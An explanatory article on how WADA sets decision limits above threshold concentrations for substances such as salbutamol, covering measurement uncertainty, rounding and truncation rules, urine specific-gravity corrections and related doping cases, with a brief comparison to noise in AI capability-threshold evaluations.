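# Decision limits and measurement uncertainty in anti-doping analysis, and the same problem for AI capability thresholds

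## Why does a laboratory need a limit above the legal threshold?

In anti-doping tests, a decision limit is the concentration above which a laboratory reports a violation. The rules allow some substances up to a set concentration, the threshold, and the decision limit for these substances is somewhat higher. Salbutamol, the drug in many asthma inhalers, has a threshold of 1.00 microgram per millilitre of urine (µg/mL) and a decision limit of 1.20. A laboratory that measures 1.10 in an athlete's sample therefore reports it as negative.

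Both figures come from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the anti-doping rules for most international sport. WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai* (2020), the Latvian text of its technical document on decision limits, requires laboratories to treat a result above the threshold but not above the decision limit as negative, however precise they believe their measurement to be. The laboratory adds a note advising the authority in charge of the case to consider the result when planning future tests, so the athlete at 1.10 faces no charge but may be tested again fairly soon. WADA replaced that edition in 2022. According to LawInSport's *WADA releases four laboratory technical documents for 2022*, the revision concerned threshold substances found together with a diuretic, a drug that increases urine output. *Decision limits for doping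 substances*, a page from the doping laboratory at DSHS Köln, lists the 2022 edition with a date of January 2026.

### How a reading of 1.10 can come from less than 1.00

To measure salbutamol, an analyst takes a small volume of urine, runs it through an instrument and compares the signal with that from a solution of known strength. Every step adds a little error. The volume may be slightly off, the instrument's response may drift, or the reference solution may be slightly weaker than labelled. If the analyst repeated the procedure many times on the same urine, the results would scatter around a central value. The usual measure of that scatter is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a result and the central value. Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values that could reasonably be the true one, given the result, and WADA has laboratories express it as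 a standard deviation.

Laboratories already report the mean of three separate determinations, which reduces the scatter but cannot remove an error that all three share. For example, a reference solution that is too weak would push all three readings up.

Errors that come from many small, independent causes tend to follow the normal curve, a symmetrical bell shape where small errors are common and large ones rare. About 68% of results fall within one standard deviation of the centre, and about 95% within two. WADA's calculation assumes this shape.

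Suppose an athlete's urine contains exactly 1.00 µg/mL of salbutamol, the legal maximum, and the laboratory's measurements have a standard deviation of 0.10 µg/mL, the largest that WADA allows for salbutamol at the threshold. If the errors have no bias in either direction, half of the readings will be above 1.00, and a laboratory that reported all of those would falsely accuse the athlete half the time. About 16 readings in 100 will be 1.10 or higher, at least one standard deviation above the true value. To reduce false accusations to 5 in 100, the laboratory has to set its limit 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, at a little over 1.16. WADA rounds this up to 1.20.

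Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% test. It is one-sided because an innocent athlete can be accused only if the reading is too high, so the whole 5% allowance goes to the upper end of the curve. A two-sided test would put 2.5% at each end and set the limit 1.96 standard deviations above the threshold.

The 95% applies to an athlete exactly at the threshold, who is the innocent athlete most likely to be reported by mistake. For an athlete at 0.80, a reading above 1.20 would require an error of four standard deviations (if the standard deviation stays at 0.10), which has a probability of about 3 in 100,000 under a normal distribution. The 95% is not the probability that an athlete with a reported result really was over the threshold. That probability also depends on how much salbutamol the tested athletes had in their urine, which the laboratory does not know.

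The idea is older than WADA. In *Testing urine for drugs*, a 1992 paper on laboratory practice, Catlin held that a concentration must exceed the cut-off by more than the experimental variation before a laboratory calls it positive. WADA added a common figure, so that the same reading leads to the same report in every laboratory.

### From a laboratory finding to a violation

WADA-accredited laboratories analyse samples for national anti-doping organisations, sports federations and event organisers. At collection, the athlete's urine goes into two bottles, A and B. The laboratory analyses the A sample and issues an adverse analytical finding if it shows a prohibited substance under WADA's rules. The athlete can then have the B sample analysed to check the result.

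For salbutamol and the other drugs in the document on decision limits, the B sample only has to confirm which substance is present. The laboratory does not have to show again that the concentration exceeds the limit. Testing the B sample therefore gives little protection to an athlete whose A reading came out too high by chance, so the limit itself has to allow for that error.

A false finding would seriously harm an athlete because of strict liability. *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances* (Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien, 2023, International Sports Law Journal) explains how this works under the World Anti-Doping Code, the main rulebook, which WADA first issued in 2003. The presence of a prohibited substance in the sample is itself the violation, whether or not the athlete took it on purpose or gained anything from it. A panel considers intent and fault afterwards,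 when it decides the length of the ban, and an athlete who wants to show an absence of fault must normally first show how the substance got into the body. An adverse finding usually becomes a violation, but some athletes have a therapeutic use exemption, which is medical permission to use the drug.

### Any amount, a reporting level, or a threshold

Salbutamol is unusual in having a threshold. For most substances on WADA's Prohibited List, including anabolic steroids, any amount counts as long as the laboratory identifies the substance according to WADA's criteria.

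*Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?*, a critique of the rules in force in 2019, objects that this makes the result depend on the laboratory. Some laboratories have more sensitive equipment than others, so the same urine could be positive in one and negative in another. This objection is harder to answer than the paper's other argument, that without a decision limit nobody can assess a test's specificity, the share of people who have not doped whom the test correctly clears. That argument goes too far, because WADA's identification criteria are themselves a decision rule, and a laboratory can test them on urine it knows to be clean.

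WADA's partial answer has been the minimum reporting level, a concentration below which laboratories do not report certain substances that have no threshold. Duffy and colleagues count more than 30 such substances, plus a few whole classes. The usual reason for setting a level is contamination. *Generic Pharmaceuticals as a Source of Diuretic Contamination in Athletes* (Eichner, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes nine positive tests that traces of diuretics in permitted generic medicines could explain. The traces were within the US Food and Drug Administration's limits for manufacturers. Sport bans diuretics chiefly because they can mask other drugs, so a sensible reporting level lies above what a contaminated pill would leave in urine and below what an athlete would need for masking. In 2021 WADA chose 20 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) for six diuretics.

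A reporting level involves a cruder measurement than a threshold does. According to Duffy and colleagues, the laboratory compares the athlete's sample with a single reference sample at 120% of the level (24 ng/mL for those diuretics) and reports a finding only if the athlete's sample gives the stronger signal. This also allows for error, but the margin is 20% for every substance. For threshold substances, the laboratory must determine the concentration itself, and WADA bases the margin on the uncertainty of each measurement.

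The technical document covers eight threshold substances. Two are asthma drugs, salbutamol and formoterol, which athletes may inhale up to a maximum dose. WADA's *Prohibited List* (2026) allows 1,600 micrograms of salbutamol over 24 hours, with no more than 600 in any eight hours, and treats a urine concentration above 1,000 ng/mL (1.00 µg/mL) as inconsistent with therapeutic use. The threshold is an indirect check on the dose, which nobody can measure directly. Four others are stimulants, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which is common in cold remedies. The seventh is morphine, which can appear in the urine of someone who has taken codeine, a permitted painkiller. The eighth is carboxy-THC, which laboratories use to detect cannabis use. Separate documents cover hormones such as human growth hormone and chorionic gonadotrophin, where a ban on any amount would make no sense because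 the body produces them.

The threshold does not apply if a laboratory finds salbutamol, formoterol or one of the four stimulants together with a diuretic or another masking agent. Any quantity of the drug then counts, unless the athlete has an exemption for it as well as for the masking agent. Someone who can dilute or otherwise alter their urine can also alter the concentration, which makes the measurement much less reliable. Nunes, Carneiro and colleagues (2026), in *Stressing the limits of capillary blood in anti-doping analysis*, warn that urinary concentrations can mislead even without tampering, because people differ so much in how they process a drug. Two athletes may inhale the same permitted dose and produce quite different readings. The margin between the threshold and the decision limit covers errors in measuring the urine, but not these differences between athletes.

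### Jack, Rickard and the piecemeal growth of the limits

WADA introduced these regimes piecemeal. Some thresholds date from the first Prohibited List in 2004, and laboratories had to account for measurement uncertainty from the same year, but the term "decision limit" appeared only in 2010. Before 2022, WADA had no general list of minimum reporting levels. Its older documents gave a minimum required performance level, the concentration that every laboratory had to be able to detect. WADA warned that this was neither a threshold nor a detection limit, and that a finding below it could still be adverse. From 2009 on, footnotes advised laboratories not to report some substances below a given fraction of that level.

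Duffy and two fellow lawyers complain that WADA has explained few of its changes to the decision limits. In 2013 it raised the threshold for carboxy-THC from 15 to 150 ng/mL. The inhaled asthma drugs salbutamol and formoterol have thresholds, while salmeterol and vilanterol have reporting levels, and the lawyers could find no WADA document that explains the difference. They base the rest of their argument on two Australian swimmers.

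Shayna Jack gave a urine sample at a training camp in June 2019. The laboratory found ligandrol, a muscle-building drug for which WADA had set no threshold or reporting level. An expert called the amount "pharmacologically irrelevant", meaning too small to improve performance. Jack searched for the source but never found it, so she could not argue that she bore no fault. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the tribunal that hears doping disputes, accepted that she had not doped intentionally, but she served a two-year ban and missed the Tokyo Olympics.

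Brenton Rickard swam in the heats for the Australian medley relay team that won bronze at the 2012 London Olympics. In 2020 he learned that a new analysis of his London sample had found furosemide, a diuretic, at 6 ng/mL. In 2012 laboratories only had to be able to detect diuretics at 250 ng/mL. Rickard believed that an over-the-counter medicine had contained traces of the drug, but under strict liability that explanation would probably not have saved the medal for him or his teammates. The International Olympic Committee took the case to CAS in November 2020. Rickard had spent about $50,000 on lawyers by the time it dropped the case in August 2021, when a new reporting level of 20 ng/mL was being adopted.

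The article concludes from these cases that WADA should review every substance on the list and decide whether it needs a decision limit or a reporting level. The argument is strong for Rickard, because WADA itself came to accept that furosemide at his concentration could not have masked anything. Jack's case is less clear. As the article acknowledges, a trace of ligandrol could come from accidental contact or be left over from a deliberate course. Her hair test suggested that she was not a long-term user but could not exclude a single dose. A reporting level would have spared her, but it would also spare a doper who was tested a few days too late. To address this, the article proposes that laboratories flag low findings for investigation and further testing, much as they now do for salbutamol at 1.10.

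Measurement error did not decide either case. Rickard's 6 ng/mL would have stayed far below 20 ng/mL with any plausible uncertainty, and any amount of ligandrol counted against Jack. Both swimmers lacked a threshold set at the right level. Choosing that level is a question of pharmacology, contamination and fairness, which a statistical margin cannot settle. The margin only sets how far above the threshold a reading must be before anyone may treat it as proof.

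WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025), which takes effect in January 2027, also sets out when a changed limit applies. Laboratories must apply a change that favours athletes as soon as WADA publishes it, but a lowered limit does not apply to samples collected before its effective date.

### Capability thresholds for AI models

AI developers face a similar problem. Several have adopted safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability (such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon) at which the developer commits to act. To check whether a model has reached a threshold, evaluators set it tasks and score the results. The score varies with the choice of tasks, with chance from one run to the next, and with elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out the model's best performance. Suppose a policy requires action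 once a model can solve more than half of a large family of tasks, and an evaluation draws 100 of them at random. If a model can solve exactly half of the family, random sampling alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A score of 55 out of 100 is therefore one standard deviation above the threshold, like the salbutamol sample at 1.10, and the developer has to decide whether to treat the model as having crossed it.

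## How is a decision limit calculated?

WADA works out a decision limit from two numbers: the threshold, and the largest measurement uncertainty that it allows a laboratory to have at that threshold. It adds 1.645 times the uncertainty to the threshold and rounds the result up to two significant figures. In symbols, before the rounding,

DL = T + 1.645 × u_c_Max

where T is the threshold, DL the decision limit and u_c_Max the maximum permitted uncertainty. The "c" stands for "combined", because the figure puts all sources of error together into one standard deviation. For most substances WADA takes it from the spread of results that laboratories obtain when they all measure the same test samples. The distance between the threshold and the decision limit is the guard band.

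Laboratories must report concentrations above the decision limit, which people easily confuse with the threshold. DSHS Köln's *Summary of Urinary Concentrations* lists the thresholds under a heading that wrongly describes them as the concentrations above which laboratories must report.

### Where the 1.645 comes from

Take again an athlete exactly at the threshold, whose readings follow a normal curve centred on T with a standard deviation of u. Any reading can then be expressed as a number of standard deviations above the threshold:

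z = (reading − T) / u

For this athlete, z follows the standard normal curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is true for every drug and unit, so one calculation works for the whole list.

The laboratory needs a limit of the form T + k × u that this athlete's readings will exceed only 5% of the time. A reading is above T + k × u exactly when z is above k, so k must be the point on the standard normal curve with 95% of the area to its left. Printed tables show 94.95% of the area below 1.64 and 95.05% below 1.65, so k is halfway between them, at 1.645. Metrologists call k the coverage factor. A rule that allowed a false-report rate of 10% at the threshold would use 1.28, and one that allowed 1% would use 2.33.

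The derivation holds only if the laboratory knows its standard deviation well. If the standard deviation is estimated from only ten measurements, the usual correction for the uncertainty in that estimate (Student's t distribution) would raise the factor to 1.83. WADA assumes that its uncertainty figures rest on enough data to make the correction unnecessary.

### The eight limits

The thresholds, percentages and decision limits in this table are from WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020), the Latvian text of the edition that took effect in April 2021. The other columns are calculated from them. The last column shows the guard band divided by u_c_Max, which is the number of standard deviations in the guard band after rounding.

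| Substance | T | u_c_Max (% of T) | u_c_Max | T + 1.645 × u_c_Max | DL | Guard band ÷ u_c_Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salbutamol | 1.00 µg/mL | 10 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 1.20 µg/mL | 2.0 |
| Formoterol | 40.0 ng/mL | 15 | 6.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 ng/mL | 1.7 |
| Cathine | 5.00 µg/mL | 10 | 0.50 | 5.82 | 6.00 µg/mL | 2.0 |
| Ephedrine | 10.0 µg/mL | 5 | 0.50 | 10.8 | 11.0 µg/mL | 2.0 |
| Methylephedrine | 10.0 µg/mL | 5 | 0.50 | 10.8 | 11.0 µg/mL | 2.0 |
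| Pseudoephedrine | 150 µg/mL | 5 | 7.5 | 162 | 170 µg/mL | 2.7 |
| Morphine | 1.00 µg/mL | 15 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 1.30 µg/mL | 2.0 |
| Carboxy-THC | 150 ng/mL | 10 | 15 | 175 | 180 ng/mL | 2.0 |

The Latvian text misprints nanograms as micrograms in the carboxy-THC row. WADA's explanatory note on cannabis confirms the threshold of 150 ng/mL and the decision limit of 180 ng/mL.

For morphine, 15% of the threshold of 1.00 is 0.15, and multiplying that by 1.645 gives a guard band of 0.247 before rounding. Adding this to the threshold gives 1.247, which rounds up to 1.3 at two significant figures. For formoterol, 15% of 40 is 6, the guard band is 9.87, and the sum of 49.87 rounds up to 50. For pseudoephedrine, 5% of 150 is 7.5, the guard band is 12.3, and the sum of 162.3 rounds up to 170.

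Rounding raises some limits much more than others. It adds almost nothing for formoterol, whose sum falls just below a round number, but it adds 7.7 µg/mL for pseudoephedrine, which is more than a standard deviation. Rounding also makes the choice of 1.645 matter less than the derivation suggests. For salbutamol, any factor above 1 and up to 2 gives the same limit of 1.20, so WADA could have set the false-report rate at the threshold to 10% or 2.5% without changing the limit. Because WADA always rounds up, the risk of a false report for an athlete at the threshold is never higher than the rate set in the formula, and is usually lower.

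WADA's limit for cathine, a stimulant related to ephedrine, is the only one of the eight that does not follow the rule. The formula gives 5.82, which rounds up to 5.9, but the limit is 6.00. A typing error is unlikely, since the same limit appears in WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai* (2019), the Latvian text of an earlier edition, and WADA repeated it when it announced the 2022 edition. Perhaps someone rounded 5.82 up to the next whole number, which is what the rule amounts to for ephedrine, but WADA gives no reason in either text. The higher limit favours athletes, since a reading of 5.95 is negative but would be an adverse finding under a limit of 5.90.

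### From three readings to a report

Before comparing a result with the limit, the laboratory has to know which forms of the drug to count, because counting the wrong ones gives a wrong result even if the measurement is careful. The body attaches a sugar-like acid to many drugs to make them easier to excrete, so urine contains both the free drug and this bound form, called a glucuronide. WADA counts both forms for salbutamol, formoterol, morphine and carboxy-THC, but only the free form for the four stimulants.

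The laboratory truncates the mean of its three determinations to three significant figures, dropping the remaining digits without rounding, so 11.29 becomes 11.2. It reports an adverse finding only if the truncated figure is greater than the decision limit, so a result equal to the limit is negative.

In WADA's example, a laboratory measures ephedrine in a sample at 11.208 µg/mL. It truncates the result to 11.2, which exceeds the decision limit of 11.0, and reports an adverse finding. The report must state the result, that it exceeds the limit, and the laboratory's relative uncertainty near the threshold, which is 3.6% in this case. If the uncertainty were above 5%, the laboratory would not meet WADA's conditions for reporting the substance. A result of 10.7 would be negative, with the usual advice to consider further tests of the athlete (target testing).

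The same 11.208 would have been negative two years earlier. Under the 2019 edition, laboratories truncated a result to the number of decimal places in the limit. WADA wrote the ephedrine limit as 11 at the time, so 11.208 would have been truncated to 11, which does not exceed the limit. In April 2021, the lowest reportable result fell from 12.0 to 11.1 for ephedrine, from 1.3 to 1.21 for salbutamol, and from 1.4 to 1.31 for morphine. It did not change for pseudoephedrine and carboxy-THC, whose limits already had three digits.

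By changing the truncation rule, WADA made the test stricter for six of the eight substances while every decision limit stayed the same. For salbutamol, the distance between the threshold and the lowest reportable result shrank by almost a third. Comparing cases from different years therefore means checking the truncation rule as well as the limit. WADA's 2027 standard has a rule for samples collected before a limit is lowered, and it is broad enough to cover a change in truncation. If a sample collected before the change would be an adverse finding only under the new edition, the laboratory reports it as negative and records the details in a comment.

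A result just above the decision limit may look less certain than it is, because laboratories commonly quote results with a two-sided 95% interval of about two standard deviations on each side. For the ephedrine sample, the standard deviation is 3.6% of 11.2, or 0.40, so the interval runs from about 10.4 to 12.0. Its lower end is below the decision limit of 11.0, which might suggest that the laboratory has not shown that the sample exceeds the limit.

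WADA rejects this reading. The laboratory has to show that the concentration exceeds the threshold of 10.0. The guard band in the decision limit already allows for measurement error, so requiring the whole interval to lie above that limit would count the same uncertainty twice. The appropriate check is one-sided and uses a factor of 1.645. Subtracting 1.645 × 0.40 from 11.2 leaves 10.5, which is above the threshold.

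### Correcting for concentrated urine

A dehydrated athlete passes less water, so the same amount of drug is more concentrated in the urine. To avoid penalising dehydration, WADA raises the decision limit for concentrated urine. Laboratories measure how concentrated the urine is by its specific gravity (SG), which is its density relative to water. WADA takes an SG of 1.020 as the reference value for a normally hydrated person. The part above 1.000, the value for pure water, reflects the dissolved material. If the kidneys excrete the same material in half the water, that part roughly doubles, from 0.020 to 0.040, and the drug concentration should double too.

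The correction multiplies the limit by the ratio of the two excesses:

adjusted DL = DL × (SG_max − 1) / (1.020 − 1)

Here SG_max is the measured specific gravity plus 0.002. The added 0.002 allows for error in measuring the specific gravity and is a second guard band in the athlete's favour. It is statistically wider than the first because WADA uses a two-sided interval with a factor of 2 for it.

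The correction starts when the measured specific gravity is above 1.018. At 1.018, SG_max is 1.020 and the formula multiplies the limit by exactly 1, so the limit doesn't jump when the correction begins. Each further 0.001 raises the limit by 5% of its original value. The salbutamol limit is 1.92 µg/mL at 1.030 and 2.52 µg/mL, more than double the uncorrected limit, at 1.040, the highest value WADA tabulates.

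In WADA's worked example, a sample has a specific gravity of 1.022 and a carboxy-THC reading of 216.7 ng/mL. Adding 0.002 to the specific gravity gives 1.024. The ratio is 0.024 / 0.020 = 1.2, which raises the limit from 180 to 216 ng/mL. The laboratory truncates its reading to 216, which does not exceed the adjusted limit, so the result is negative.

That athlete avoids a finding by less than 1 ng/mL, and only because of the conventions. The reading of 216.7 would have exceeded the limit of 216 if it had not been truncated, and without the extra 0.002 the ratio would have been 1.1 and the limit 198. WADA also truncates the adjusted limit, which lowers it slightly but cannot produce a finding below the exact limit. At a specific gravity of 1.019, for instance, the ephedrine limit of 11.55 becomes 11.5, and a truncated result must be at least 11.6 to exceed it.

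Small errors in specific gravity can therefore decide a case. When laboratories confirm a finding in the A sample, they measure specific gravity again with a digital refractometer, which infers density from how far the liquid bends light. According to WADA's notice of a 2019 revision, reproduced in Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*, a densitometer is also acceptable, but only for the initial screening. Laboratories round the value to the nearest 0.001, so a reading of 1.0225 counts as 1.023. For the cannabis sample above, a difference of 0.001 would move the limit from 216 to 225.

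WADA never lowers the limit for dilute urine. For example, a laboratory might find 0.90 µg/mL of salbutamol, which is below the threshold, at a specific gravity of 1.010 in an athlete who has drunk a lot of fluid. The limit stays at 1.20 µg/mL, so the result is negative. If the formula applied in both directions, the limit would be 0.72 µg/mL and the laboratory would report the result. The correction protects dehydrated athletes from a false finding, but it does not help catch athletes whose urine is dilute.

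### When a diuretic or another drug is present

An athlete could exploit this gap with a diuretic. A urine sample with 1.60 µg/mL of salbutamol at a specific gravity of 1.020 is over the adjusted limit of 1.32. If a diuretic doubles the volume of urine, the concentration falls to 0.80 and the specific gravity to about 1.010, and the sample passes. The exception for diuretics and other masking agents closes the gap. When a sample contains one, the laboratory only has to identify the asthma drug or stimulant, with no guard band and no correction for specific gravity.

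The exception covers the asthma drugs salbutamol and formoterol at any concentration, but it covers a stimulant only if its estimated concentration is above the minimum reporting level for stimulants. This difference fits the scope of the bans. In the 2019 edition, WADA noted that the asthma drugs are prohibited at all times and the stimulants only in competition, so a trace of a stimulant on competition day could be left over from permitted use. The exception does not cover morphine or carboxy-THC. LawInSport reported that the 2022 edition adjusted these provisions to fit the new reporting levels for diuretics and clarified what happens when the athlete has a therapeutic use exemption for either drug.

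Because the body turns some codeine into morphine, WADA sets two conditions for reporting morphine in a sample that also contains codeine. The morphine concentration must be above the decision limit and at least 2.00 times the codeine concentration. A sample with 1.80 µg/mL of morphine and 1.20 µg/mL of codeine is over the morphine limit of 1.30 µg/mL, but the ratio is only 1.50, so the laboratory reports a negative result. If codeine is above 5.00 µg/mL, WADA treats the sample as evidence of codeine use alone, and the laboratory does not need to measure the morphine.

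WADA adds no guard band to this ratio, although both concentrations carry error. If each had an independent relative uncertainty of 15%, the ratio's uncertainty would be about 21%, and a measured 2.00 could easily come from a true value of 1.7. A ratio of exactly 2.00 also counts against the athlete. The morphine concentration still has its own margin, which gives the athlete some protection, but the main formula's allowance for uncertainty does not extend to every number on which a finding depends.

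The origin of cathine can be similarly unclear, because it can come from pseudoephedrine. A laboratory that finds cathine above 6.00 µg/mL and pseudoephedrine below its own limit still reports the cathine as an adverse finding. It also states the pseudoephedrine concentration and comments on whether pseudoephedrine could explain the cathine. Under the 2019 edition, the authority handling the case then decided whether there had been a violation. A guard band cannot settle where the cathine came from, because even a concentration that is above the limit beyond reasonable doubt may be due to a cold remedy containing pseudoephedrine.

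### Why every laboratory uses the same limit

Before 1 September 2010, laboratories also had to allow for uncertainty, but each used its own estimate, so a laboratory with precise equipment could report an athlete at a concentration that a less precise one could not. For ephedrine, with the factor of 1.645, a laboratory whose uncertainty is 3.6% at the threshold would have a limit of 10.6 µg/mL, and one at the permitted maximum of 5% would have a limit of 10.8 µg/mL. If both measured a sample at 10.7 µg/mL, only the first would report it as positive.

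The common limit removed this difference. WADA says its document is meant to harmonise how laboratories report. Each laboratory must show that its uncertainty does not exceed the maximum, but any further precision does not affect the limit. When each laboratory set its own limit, one that underestimated its uncertainty also set its limit too low, which raised the risk of wrongly reporting an athlete. With a common limit, the same mistake does much less harm as long as the laboratory's true uncertainty is within the maximum.

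The drawback is that precise laboratories cannot use all of their precision. The laboratory in the example could show with 95% confidence that an ephedrine reading of 10.7 came from a concentration above the threshold, yet it must report the sample as negative. WADA has chosen to let some such athletes go so that it can treat all athletes alike. That seems reasonable because athletes cannot choose the laboratory, and the advice to consider target testing means that some of them may still be caught.

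WADA has revised the document repeatedly since 2010, usually to clarify procedure. The largest change to a threshold was the tenfold increase for carboxy-THC in May 2013. According to WADA's note, it raised the threshold to reduce the number of findings caused by cannabis use out of competition, which it does not prohibit. The International Weightlifting Federation's notice *New Threshold Level for Cannabis* (2013) adds that the new threshold applied to all samples laboratories received after 11 May, and that WADA advised against pursuing pending cases, for reasons of fairness.

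WADA issued another edition in 2014 and replaced it in December 2016 with one that took effect immediately. According to IWF's *WADA Published the Technical Document TD2017DL* (2016), the new edition clarified how laboratories should decide whether a result complies. Glycerol, which once had a threshold of 4.3 milligrams per millilitre, was removed from the Prohibited List in January 2018. Two versions appeared in 2019, and the notice of the second stated explicitly that WADA rounds the limits up to the second significant figure. The 2021 edition introduced the current truncation rule and covered only substances from outside the body, leaving hormones to separate documents.

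The 2022 edition replaced it on 1 January of that year. WADA's announcement, as published by LawInSport, mentions no change to any of the eight limits, but specifies that the cathine figures also cover the l-enantiomer, the molecule's mirror image. The technical documents WADA issued in September 2025, listed in Football Legal's *WADA Publishes New Relevant Materials (September 2025)* (2025), dealt with dried blood spots and blood transfusions. The laboratory standard that takes effect in January 2027 cites the document on decision limits without a year, so it is unclear whether a new edition will accompany it.

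## How do laboratories know how uncertain their measurements are?

A laboratory must estimate the uncertainty of its own measurements. It can use what it knows about each step of the procedure, repeated measurements of control samples, or comparisons with other laboratories. In the workshop paper *Measurement Uncertainty*, Van Eenoo, Spaerkeer and Delbeke of Ghent University's doping laboratory point out that there is no true value to check such an estimate against, and that chemists still disagree about how to make it. A laboratory may report a threshold substance only if its estimated combined standard uncertainty, u_c, is within WADA's maximum, and it must make a new estimate whenever it changes the procedure.

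### One urine sample, from bottle to concentration

The laboratory first screens the sample, which gives a rough concentration. WADA does not require laboratories to allow for uncertainty at this stage. If the screening result is near or above the decision limit, the analyst confirms it by measuring fresh portions of urine, normally three, from the A bottle. If too little urine is left for three, the analyst measures as many as possible, which makes the mean less certain.

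*Measurement Uncertainty and Validation for Quantitation of Salbutamol in Human Urine* (2022) describes one such procedure. It relies on an internal standard, a fixed amount of a substance that behaves like the drug but gives a separate signal. The internal standard is salbutamol-d3, which is salbutamol with three hydrogen atoms replaced by deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The laboratory calculates the concentration from the ratio of the drug's signal to the internal standard's. If the pipette delivers 2% too little urine, the ratio and the result are 2% too low, whereas too little internal standard makes both too high.

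An enzyme then releases the salbutamol that the body has bound as a glucuronide. If the reaction stops early, some of the drug stays bound and the result is too low. The internal standard cannot correct for this error, because it was never bound.

Next the analyst extracts the drug from the urine with a resin column and an organic solvent. Some of the drug stays behind, and the share that comes through is called the recovery. The internal standard helps most here because it goes through the same steps and has nearly the same losses, so the ratio between the two hardly changes.

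The laboratory treats the sample chemically to make salbutamol easier to vaporise, then puts it into a gas chromatograph. The vapour travels along a 17-metre tube, where different substances move at different speeds, and the run takes just under 14 minutes. At the end of the tube, a mass spectrometer breaks the molecules into charged fragments and measures the signal at masses typical of salbutamol and of its heavier twin. Drift in the detector affects both signals about equally, but another substance in the urine can distort one of them if it leaves the tube at the same time and gives a fragment of the same mass.

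To turn the ratio into a concentration, the analyst runs calibration samples of known concentration, from 250 to 2,000 ng/mL in this method, and fits a line through the results. An error in the known concentrations carries over to every athlete's result. Van Eenoo and colleagues therefore advise laboratories to prepare control samples from a different solution than the calibration samples. Solutions degrade in storage, and a control made from the same degraded solution would not reveal the error.

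### Building the estimate up from each source

WADA accepts three approaches to estimating u_c and lets laboratories combine them. The modelling approach, also called bottom-up, comes from the international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. The laboratory writes its result y as a function f of the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, such as volumes, signals and reference concentrations. It estimates a standard deviation u(xᵢ) for each input and combines them:

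u_c(y) = √[ Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² × u(xᵢ)² ]

The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is how much the result changes per unit change in xᵢ. This form of the formula holds only if the inputs vary independently. When the function only multiplies and divides the inputs, the laboratory can combine their percentage uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the reference solution contributes 2%, pipetting 1%, the calibration line 3% and recovery 4%. The squares add up to 4 + 1 + 9 + 16 = 30, so the combined uncertainty is the square root of 30, or about 5.5%. Adding the percentages directly would give 10%, as if all four errors always shifted the result in the same direction. Squaring also gives the largest source the most influence on the total. Eliminating the pipetting error would lower the total only to 5.4%, while halving the recovery error would lower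 it to 4.2%.

WADA values this approach because it shows a laboratory where to improve. Its weakness is that it leaves out any source of uncertainty the analyst overlooks. An analyst who forgot that some of the drug stays bound would calculate a lower uncertainty and have no sign that anything was missing.

### Using the laboratory's own control samples

The in-house approach, one of two top-down approaches, estimates uncertainty from a laboratory's own results. In the Ghent method for cannabis, the analyst runs every urine sample with a control that contains the main cannabis metabolite at the threshold concentration. Over months or years, different technicians run the controls on different instruments, with new reagents and calibrations. The standard deviation of the control results therefore reflects many sources of uncertainty, including some that nobody has listed. The difference between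 their mean and the known concentration is the long-term bias. Van Eenoo and colleagues also account for the purity of the reference standard, which they take from its certificate.

Their figures for salbutamol, at 500 ng/mL, supply a real budget: 36.5 ng/mL for precision, 33.8 for bias and 0.007 for purity.

u_c = √(36.5² + 33.8² + 0.007²) = 49.7 ng/mL, or 9.9%

Purity makes no practical difference to the uncertainty. Bias matters almost as much as scatter, and a laboratory that counted only scatter would have estimated the uncertainty at 7.3%. Critics had objected that top-down estimates are often too low because they leave out bias. The Ghent paper addresses this objection by including bias.

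The table sets five of the Ghent estimates beside the maximum that WADA now allows. The percentages are calculated from the published figures.

| Substance | Concentration | Precision | Bias | u_c | u_c (%) | WADA's maximum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salbutamol | 500 ng/mL | 36.5 | 33.8 | 49.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Cathine | 5 µg/mL | 0.465 | 0.289 | 0.547 | 10.9 | 10 |
| Ephedrine | 10 µg/mL | 0.983 | 0.55 | 1.126 | 11.3 | 5 |
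| Methylephedrine | 10 µg/mL | 0.568 | 0.164 | 0.591 | 5.9 | 5 |
| Morphine | 1 µg/mL | 0.113 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 11.5 | 15 |

The ephedrine estimate is more than twice the present maximum. Part of the gap arises because the Ghent precision figures appear to describe single control samples, while laboratories now report the mean of three determinations. For a mean of n determinations, WADA divides the square of the precision figure by n and leaves the bias unchanged. This lowers the ephedrine estimate to 7.9%, which is still too high for a laboratory to report ephedrine today. The division also understates the uncertainty, because three portions that a laboratory analyses in one batch share the same calibration and technician, so the variation from day to day does not average out.

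WADA's formula for the bias has three parts:

u_bias = √(Δ² + s²/n + u_ref²)

Here Δ is the difference between the laboratory's mean and the reference value, s²/n accounts for the laboratory having measured the reference sample only n times, and u_ref is the uncertainty of the reference value. A laboratory that reads 3% high can therefore leave its results as they are and declare a larger uncertainty. This treats a one-sided error as if it could go either way, even though the error raises the reading for every athlete whose sample the laboratory tests.

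The 2022 salbutamol validation suggests that methods have improved a lot. Repeated results scattered by only 1.85% to 2.85%, and results for control samples were between 95.5% and 107.0% of the known value. The paper gives an expanded uncertainty, which is u_c multiplied by a coverage factor, of 8.28%. This makes u_c 4.1% if the factor is 2, or 5.0% if it is 1.645, which is at most about half of what WADA allows. A stricter analyst might treat the largest deviation from the known value, 7.04%, as uncorrected bias. Combining that with the 2.85% scatter would give a u_c of 7.6%, which is still within WADA's limit.

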